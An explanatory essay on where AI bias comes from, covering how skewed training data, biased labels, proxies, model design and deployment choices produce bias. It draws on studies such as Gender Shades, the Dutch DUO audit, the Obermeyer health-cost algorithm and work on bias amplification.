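# Where AI bias comes from: training data, the interests behind it, and the limits of bias audits

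## What AI bias means and how training data is made

An AI system is biased when it systematically treats some groups of people or viewpoints differently from others in a way that someone has reason to object to. Bias occurs in programs that score loan applicants or rank job candidates, and in language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of text. Most explanations of AI bias begin with training data, the examples a model learns from.

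Social care in London supplies a clear case. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took case notes about 617 older people, produced a second version of each with only the person's sex changed, and had four language models summarise both. Google's Gemma used the word "complex" 167 times in its summaries about men and 105 times in those about women. In one summary a man had a fall, then delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman with the identical notes had a fall and "subsequent health complications". Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference on any of Rickman's measures. (Llama 3 had also written the sex-swapped notes, which might have flattered it, though Rickman threw out every pair whose sentences did not match in length.)

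LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers. Rickman did not follow any summary through to a decision about someone's care, so harm to women is reasonable to fear but was not measured.

### Two senses of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean any error that leans consistently one way, unlike random error, which averages out. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy for everybody is statistically biased, but it doesn't put any group at a disadvantage to another. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) discuss the statistical, legal and social meanings of bias in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They argue that the statistical meaning leaves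 out much of what goes wrong.

Accurate results can also be socially biased. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women, which would be accurate but would also reinforce a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women, adding statistical bias to reduce social bias.

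Rickman's results are easy to misread in a similar way. Two automatic sentiment scorers rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women. Councils allocate care by need, so a more negative summary makes a stronger case for help, and the difference may disadvantage women rather than men. Deciding whom a difference in tone disadvantages therefore requires some knowledge of what the text is for.

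Suresh and Guttag also separate two sorts of harm, following earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. Allocative harm occurs when a group loses an opportunity or a resource, such as a loan. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group or reinforces a stereotype about it. Their example is a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when the user types an African American name. The advertisement reinforces a stereotype even if no lender sees it, and if a lender does see it and refuses the loan, the harm is allocative. Skewed treatment of viewpoints, as when a language model describes one party's policies more warmly than another's, is mostly a representational harm, since nobody is applying for an opportunity or resource.

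### From collection to deployment

Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its own. Its Olmo models are therefore useful for seeing how training data is made. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model from every stage.

Making training data starts with collection, when developers decide which sources to copy. Olmo 3's developers chose mainly web pages, along with a large new set of academic PDFs. After cleaning, the pool came to 9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People who write little online barely appear in such a pool. Image collections have a similar problem. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, came from the United States,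 compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They also report that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising categories such as "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a perfectly proportional sample can cause problems, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples, which gives the model less to learn from.

The developers then filter the data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages used to train OLMo 2, the institute's previous model, came from a collection that kept only the top 10% of a de-duplicated crawl, as rated by a small automatic classifier. A classifier of this kind learns from examples of good and bad text, so whoever picks the examples decides what counts as good writing. If the examples lean towards one kind of English, the classifier removes pages in other kinds along with the spam. The Olmo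 3 team added a method that repeats higher-rated documents, which gives the quality score even more weight.

Labelling matters most for systems that predict an outcome for a person. A label is the answer attached to each example, and it often stands in for something nobody recorded. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of "arrested" standing in for "committed a crime" and "doctor prescribed pain medication" for "was in pain". An employer or agency usually picks the label because it is already in the files. If police patrol one district more heavily, arrests will overstate that district's share of crime, and a model trained on them will repeat the error.

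Pretraining, the longest stage in making a language model, needs no annotators because the model learns to predict the next token, which is already in the text. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the prediction error. Olmo 3 trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion that its team chose to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Engineers choose the mix of data and how to measure error. If they average the error over all examples, common cases count most, and a model can score well while doing badly on a small group. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) draws on a later version of Suresh and Guttag's list, which includes "learning bias" for modelling choices that widen such gaps. "Aggregation bias" means fitting one model to populations that need different ones, such as male and female patients who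 have different symptoms of the same disease.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The Olmo 3 team used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards, many of them for answers that a program could check. Somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like, and the model picks up that person's tastes. Another model wrote some of the example answers, known as synthetic data, so the assistant could pick up that model's habits too. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining. But that small share is a poor guide to post-training's influence, because the team used the same base model to make one version that writes out long reasoning and another that answers directly.

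Bias can also arise from how a model is used. If a model gives each applicant a probability, the organisation using it must choose a cut-off, and changing the cut-off can change who gains and who loses. The model may also be used on people who differ from those in its training data, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of a model trained on data from Boston and used in Indianapolis. Users may rely on a tool more than its designers intended, and *ECHO* (2025) highlights the shift from assisting a human decision to making it. These decisions then change the world from which later data is collected.

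Before any of this, someone decided that the problem called for an AI system. Schwartz and colleagues treat that early stage as itself a source of bias, and stress that it matters who controls it.

### Why deleting the column does not work

Removing race or sex from the data fails to prevent bias because of proxies, which are other features that predict group membership.

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, scored more than 350,000 students for the risk that they were improperly drawing a grant for living away from home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score used type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. It never used ethnic origin. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. Holstege and colleagues grouped students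 from the 2014 data into clusters by those three features. In the cluster that fared worst, DUO's rules marked 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% of all students in the cluster had a non-European migration background. In the cluster that fared best, the figures were 3% and 10%.

The minister said that background had not been a criterion, but that the criteria were more common among students with a migration background, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. DUO's score used fixed rules rather than a trained model, so skewed training data cannot be the only source of bias.

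It is unclear how well the score identified real misuse. DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students in the data, so Holstege and colleagues compared how often each group was marked high-risk rather than how often the mark was correct. European law allows a neutral rule that affects groups unequally if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues considered DUO's rules unjustified.

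A trained model finds proxies without anyone choosing them. In an invented example, two districts are of equal size, and group A makes up 80% of South and 20% of North, with group B making up the rest. In the past, managers hired 50% of applicants from A and 30% from B, wherever they lived. Deleting the group column from the records still leaves a difference between the districts, because 46% of applicants from South got jobs, against 34% from North. A model given only the district will therefore rank applicants from South higher. If the employer then hires everyone from South and no one from North, it hires 80% of A and 20% of B, a wider gap than the managers produced.

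Free text does not even have a column for sex that could be deleted. Rickman had to leave out notes that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because the situations they described would not be comparable if the person's sex were changed.

Deleting data on ethnicity also makes bias harder to detect. European privacy law restricts collecting such data, and auditors could check DUO's score against students' origins only because the national statistics office supplied group totals.

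### Measuring a difference in outcomes

In hiring, the usual measure starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a tool recommends or advances. Dividing a group's rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance:

- men's selection rate: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- women's selection rate: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- women's impact ratio: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

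Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The tool in the example just passes, but with 39 women the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail.

One applicant should not make that much difference, so courts also look at statistical significance. If men and women had equal chances, a gap as large as 50 against 40 would still arise by chance about 15% of the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same rates, it would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries, though the impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the people selected were suitable. Other measures compare error rates, and they can conflict with equal selection rates when the groups' base rates differ.

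US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a third kind of discrimination. The rule is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and in June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act in employment, has proposed to rescind them. Its agenda projected final action for November 2026, but no final rule had appeared when National Law Review reported that date. The human-resources association SHRM points out that these moves do not bind the courts or remove disparate impact from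 the statute. The arithmetic of the analysis also does not depend on what happens to the rule.

The two main places to look for the cause of a low ratio are the data's provenance and a bias audit. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who made and changed it, and on what terms others may use it. A bias audit examines a system's outcomes, and sometimes its data and design, for differences between groups. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish auditors by whether they are an organisation's own staff, outsiders it hires, or third parties such as regulators or journalists. An audit may examine past decisions, as the Dutch one did, or test a system on new cases. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need, at a minimum, to be able to run their own inputs through a system and see the outputs. New York City requires audits of some hiring tools.

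### Four accounts of the source

AI bias has four main explanations. The first is skewed data, where a model treats a group badly because its training examples leave the group out or misdescribe it. The second is design, which covers what the builders set the model to predict and how they tuned and used it. The third is ownership, where the interests of the people who make, label and own the data decide what goes in. The fourth is that models mostly reflect differences that already exist in the world. More than one explanation can apply to the same system.

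Suresh and Guttag tell a story that shows how a fix for one source of bias can fail on another. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and it improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable, so he also collects more records of women, but the model does not improve. Its labels are managers' opinions of the candidates, and the new records only add more of the same opinions. He needs a different label or different people to do the rating. If the opinions were fair and the women had been given fewer chances to gain the experience the job requires, a better label would not close the gap either. The employer would have to train people or openly decide to hire on some other basis.

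## The view that bias comes from skewed data

The most popular explanation of AI bias is that it comes from skewed data. On this view, if a model's training examples leave out a group or record the decisions of prejudiced people, its predictions will repeat those faults, and better data will fix them. The engineer who fixed her smile detector by collecting more pictures of women was acting on this explanation. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) states that "algorithms trained with biased data have resulted in algorithmic discrimination". IBM, whose software that study had tested, made a similar claim in a statement that *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) discusses: "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on."

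This account explains how a system can discriminate without its builders intending it to. It also predicts that changing only the data should change the bias, which researchers can test.

### Groups missing from the data

A model that sorts faces into male and female learns features that separate the two in its training pictures. If hair length separates them almost perfectly, the model will come to rely on it and will mislabel many women from places where women often wear their hair short. If the training pictures include few such women, these mistakes barely raise the average error, so training does little to correct them.

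Buolamwini and Gebru looked for this sort of failure in commercial products. The standard test sets were little help, since darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government set meant to be geographically diverse. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three grades as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through software that labels faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software mislabelled.

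| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product was right about 93.7% of all the portraits, a figure that doesn't show which people it got wrong. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which may have caused some errors. But the South African portraits were consistent and covered a wide range of skin types, and every one that the product got wrong showed a darker-skinned woman.

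None of the companies documented what training data they had used, so Buolamwini and Gebru could show a gap in performance but only infer its cause. They thought skin colour might not be fully responsible, because darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the companies' new versions in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first study, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

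The companies reduced the large gaps within about seven months of receiving the results, so the gaps were avoidable. It is less certain that broader training data was the reason. IBM and Microsoft credited it, but outsiders could not see what the data contained or whether the companies had also changed their algorithms. IBM also announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

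### Recent official tests of face recognition

Police and border agencies want software that recognises whose face it is, which is a different task from labelling a face male or female. In recognition, the more worrying error is usually the false positive, when software matches a photograph to the wrong person. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which the US standards institute NIST updated in December 2025, reports more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young, "with exceptions".

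The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. One algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women. Another wrongly matched West African women about 19 times as often as East European women, while a third had false match rates for every group within three times its rate for East European women. Part of the first gap arises because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances for a false match. That can't explain most of a 200-fold difference, and it doesn't explain the West African result, because the database held fewer West African women than East European women.

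NIST faults developers for not training on diverse faces and for not training their algorithms to equalise false positives. Only the first is a problem with the data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches instead to bad photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, which can make an algorithm miss a match however its developers trained it.

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm they were using. The laboratory searched for volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs that did not include them. The photographs were split evenly by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. With the matching threshold at 0.8, the software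 returned a false match for 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches, but the software then missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. The threshold therefore determined whether the groups differed in false matches or in missed matches.

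The National Physical Laboratory ran the same test on a replacement algorithm from Idemia. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm made no errors for any group within a range of thresholds, but that differences between groups reappeared at much higher and lower thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* adds that the police had an old version of Cognitec's product, and that the company says its later versions have much less bias.

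The Home Office bought Idemia's algorithm and said that it would begin operational tests in early 2026. It also says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every suggested match. The two algorithms produced very different gaps when given the same faces, so the gap can't be an unavoidable result of the faces themselves. But the test compared finished products, and Idemia might have had better training data, a better design or both.

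### Past decisions used as labels

A group can be well represented in the data and still have biased labels.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program for the first screening of its applicants from 1982 to 1986. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson described the case in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988. The programmer had studied how the school's selectors chose applicants, and adjusted the program until its results matched theirs in 90 to 95% of cases. The program gave lower scores to women and to people with foreign-looking names because the selectors had favoured white men. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost their chance of a place as a result. The Commission for Racial Equality, Britain's regulator at the time, found that the school had discriminated.

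The program was a success when judged by how well it matched the selectors' decisions. This makes biased labels hard to catch, because learning the prejudice helps a model score well when a developer tests it against more of the same decisions.

Amazon ran into similar trouble with a recruiting tool that gave job candidates one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the tool neutral to those terms but could not be sure it would not penalise others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying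 on them alone.

Amazon's tool is a less clear example of prejudiced labels than St George's, although people often cite it as a pure case. The published account describes a model that learned patterns from mostly male résumés, so the shortage of women and the preferences of past managers could both have played a part, and nobody outside Amazon can say how much each contributed.

### What filters take out of web text

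Filters can also leave groups out of the web text that language models learn from.

Google made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from a web crawl of April 2019. One of its cleaning rules removed any page that contained a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the rule had removed. Only about 31% of the removed pages in their sample were mainly sexual. Using an automatic dialect classifier, they estimated that the rule had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of pages in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed. In the samples the researchers read, 36% of the removed pages with "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

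Quality filters select text that resembles a chosen sample. The filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 kept web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books or pages recommended by Reddit users. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not track how factual a news source was or whether a book had won literary prizes, so although the higher-scoring articles may have been better written, it is hard to say what "quality" the filter measured apart from a particular style.

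Both studies examine filters that are now several years old. Newer corpora rely less on lists of banned words and more on trained classifiers. DataComp-LM (2024), the source of OLMo 2's web pages, trained its classifier to favour text resembling either answers to instructions, many of them written by an AI model, or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. For FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, the company Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate pages for educational value and trained a classifier on the ratings. A page is no longer removed for one rude word, but favouring explanatory prose could still thin out other kinds of writing.

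These studies measured which text the filters kept, but did not train models with and without the missing pages, so they do not show whether leaving those pages out makes a model more biased. Experiments on the data mixture of language models are meant to test this.

### Adding one fault at a time

Real datasets usually have several faults at once, so a case like Amazon's gives little evidence of which fault caused the bias. To study one fault separately, an experimenter can take an existing dataset, introduce that fault, and train a model on the result.

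Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, did this with five datasets of personal records and two of medical images. To create underrepresentation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, as if a prejudiced manager had turned down good candidates. They left the test data unchanged, so a model could not score well by reproducing the bias in its training data, as the St George's program had.

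Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates. In the income data, this is the difference between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women whom the model correctly identifies. The table gives some of these gaps in percentage points.

| Data and group compared | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
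| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Crime, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Underrepresentation had surprisingly little effect. In the income data, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group widened the gap only from 8 points to 9. Only removing the entire group did as much damage as flipping a fifth of the positive labels. This is probably because income depends on factors such as education and occupation in much the same way for both sexes, so a model can learn most of what it needs about women from records of men.

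In the last two rows of the table, unlike in the others, even flipping every label hardly widened the gap. Ceccon and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the proxies for group membership in each dataset. The model learns to rate the disadvantaged group lower if the proxies are strong, but when they are weak it can't identify the group's members, and the false labels make it rate everyone lower. In the employment and reoffending data, the true positive rates of *both* groups fell, so the small gap there doesn't show that the bad labels left the model unaffected.

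They checked this by removing the strongest proxies from the income data one by one. With all 13 features, a classifier could predict a person's sex with a score of 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With five features left, the score fell to 0.56, and flipped labels widened the gap much less. Removing proxies can therefore help where deleting the column for sex does not, but it also discards information the model may need for its task.

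The experiments have limits. Ceccon and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, though the crime data already had a 33-point gap before they altered it. They also did not base the label flips on any real pattern of prejudice, and they did not test language models.

An earlier experiment suggests that missing groups matter more. For *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in chest X-ray training sets, including the US National Institutes of Health collection that Ceccon and colleagues later used. Diagnosis got worse for whichever sex was scarce, and even a 25%/75% split caused a significant drop. They measured how well the model ranked sick patients above healthy ones, while the table above shows the gap at one cut-off, so both results can be right. Ceccon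 and colleagues also found a small but significant effect in the X-rays when they removed the whole group.

Missing groups probably matter most when the groups differ in the features the model uses, as they do in images of faces and chests, and less when the data is a table of incomes. A law or company policy that only requires a dataset to have enough people from each group will often address the less important problem.

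### The reply from those who favour better data

Someone who blames data can accept nearly all of this, because labels are data too. The experiments changed only the training data, and the models became much more biased. On this reading, the experiments refute the idea that a company can fix bias just by collecting more records of a neglected group, and they support checking the labels first.

Ceccon and colleagues come close to this position themselves. They doubt that adding people to the training set will improve fairness much, but they want developers to put well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups into the *test* set. *Gender Shades* is a good argument for doing so. It used its 1,270 portraits only for testing, and they revealed an error rate of one in three that the companies' overall accuracy figures had hidden.

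Collecting better data can create other problems. IBM responded to criticism of its software partly by building a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs, but the people in them had never agreed to help train face recognition. Some bias also remains even when the data is balanced.

Correct labels may not exist. Instead of its selectors' choices, St George's could have used a record of which students became good doctors, but only for the applicants it had admitted. It could not know how the applicants it rejected would have done.

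## The view that bias comes from what models are built to do

Another explanation for AI bias is the design of the model. On this view, changing the design should change the bias even if the data stays the same.

### The argument over a blurred photograph

In June 2020 a Twitter user posted the result of running a blurred picture of Barack Obama through PULSE, a Duke University program that sharpens pictures of faces. The result showed a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE relied on a model trained mostly on pictures of white people, and that if the model had been trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, answered that she was "sick of this framing", as Synced (2020) reported. She told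 LeCun that he couldn't attribute the harms of AI to dataset bias alone, and that he should listen to people from marginalised communities.

LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause. The Gradient reproduces his list of five causes: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and how people deploy the system. He still thought data was the main one, because deep learning finds its own features in raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design them by hand. He preferred to address bias by showing a model each category equally often during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that balancing the categories is also an algorithmic choice. As the argument grew heated, LeCun announced he was leaving Twitter, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

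PULSE offers some support to both sides. It searches for a sharp face that would match the blurred picture if blurred again. Many faces would match, so the result depends partly on how the program searches. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same picture when he started the search from different random points, without changing the underlying model or its training data. He posted examples but no measurements. PULSE's creators blamed unbalanced data. After they trained the system on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race was between 79% and 90%.

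In a reply to LeCun, El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a model trained on the whole US population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, and might make more people look black if it minimised absolute error. Suppose 100 faces fit a blurred picture, 70 of them light (scored 1) and 30 dark (scored 0), and the model must give one answer for all of them. Squared error is smallest at the average, 0.7, while absolute error is smallest at the median, 1, which is the same answer as if there were no dark faces. El Mhamdi was right that the choice of error changes the result, but in this example minimising absolute error produces a lighter face, the opposite of what he suggested.

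Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made the general case the next year in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021). She calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects its dataset. Fixing the data requires builders to know in advance which attributes will cause harm and to have complete, reliable labels for them. *Bias in the Machine?*, which discusses her argument, adds that builders rarely have that knowledge or those labels. Hooker thinks that changing a model's design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data.

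### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best evidence for the design view comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial algorithms to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

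The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and it did that well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

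All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference in cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust of doctors or discrimination by them also reduces the care Black patients receive.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working algorithm could not be expected to reach 46.5%, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used their actual ones.

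They then trained three new models on the same hospital's records, changing only the target. The table shows results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group (%) | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
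| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected, and the model also identified more of the illness. It was worse at identifying expensive patients, which matters if the programme is meant to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to change the model's target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

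Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, and if it had picked those with the worst predicted health, 26.9% would have been.

### When a different target reverses the bias

The choice of what a model predicts can even reverse the effect of prejudiced decisions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers managers who discriminate against Black applicants. A model that predicts whom the managers would hire learns their prejudice. Suppose it instead predicts job performance, using records of the people these managers hired. If the managers hired Black applicants only when they seemed exceptional, those employees will tend to outperform white colleagues with similar applications, and the model will recommend more Black applicants than unprejudiced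 managers would have hired. This result is theoretical, and it would not hold if the same managers wrote unfair performance reviews.

When the target is only a stand-in for what the builders care about, extra information can make a model worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) recommends leaving a feature out if, once builders account for the other features, it is positively correlated with the stand-in and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round. Suppose a heavily policed district has slightly less crime than its neighbour but more arrests. Adding the district as a feature would make a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

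### How a model exaggerates an imbalance

Models can also enlarge an imbalance in their training data, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training photographs. In new photographs, the model labelled 84% of the people cooking as women.

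Cooking was an extreme case. Bias increased by an average of 5 percentage points across all the activities, and by 3.6 points in a second task, recognising objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In activities that already leaned at least 70% towards one sex, the bias grew by 7.2 points on average.

A model can amplify a bias in its data because it is built to be right as often as possible. Suppose two-thirds of cooks are women, and in half the photographs the model can't tell who is cooking. If it guesses "woman" every time, it gets 67% of the unclear photographs right. If it guesses "woman" for a random two-thirds of them, it gets 56% right. But always guessing "woman" makes women 83% of the cooks in the model's labels.

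Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without changing the training data. They adjusted the model's answers over a whole batch of photographs so that the ratio of men to women stayed near the training ratio. Average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the method aims only to restore the original imbalance, it would still label two out of three cooks as women even if it worked perfectly.

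### Balanced data and hidden cues

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing the data would stop amplification. They removed pictures from the same two collections of photographs until each label appeared equally often with men and women. They then trained a second model, called an attacker, to guess the sex of the person in a photograph from its labels alone. An attacker guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

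For the activity photographs, balancing reduced the attacker's accuracy on the human-made labels from 68% to 54%, but its accuracy on the trained model's outputs fell only from 77% to 75%. For the object photographs, accuracy on the outputs fell from 70% to 63%. After adjusting for how accurate each model was, Wang and colleagues found about as much amplification with balanced data as without.

They think the cause is unlabelled features. If children often appear in cooking photographs, a model may use children as a sign of cooking. Children also appear with women more often than with men, so the model will tend to predict cooking in pictures of women even when equal numbers of men and women cook in the training set. Training the model to hide information about sex from an attacker cut amplification by 53–67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

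The experiment probably overstates amplification somewhat, because the attacker received yes-or-no labels from the humans but detailed numerical scores from the model, which can reveal more. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the model's outputs before and after balancing, which barely changed for activities.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, removed the hidden cues by creating two artificial groups, ordinary images and negatives. They turned some pictures of clothes, animals and other objects into negatives and controlled how often negatives appeared in each class. The models did not amplify bias when negatives were equally common in both classes, but they consistently exaggerated the difference when negatives were somewhat more common in one. Balancing can therefore work if the builders can balance everything that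 goes with group membership, which is much easier with artificial groups than with photographs of people.

With the data's bias held fixed, the amount of amplification still depended on the design:

- Models with very little capacity amplified more, probably because they relied on whatever was easiest to see, and so did models with a great deal of it.
- Models trained on very small or very large datasets amplified less than those in between.
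- When the group was easier to recognise than the class, models amplified heavily early in training. When the class was easier, they reduced the bias at that stage.

Builders may have to give up some accuracy to minimise bias amplification. Hall and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty that keeps a model's internal numbers small, and the setting that minimised amplification was nearly three times as high as the one that gave the best accuracy.

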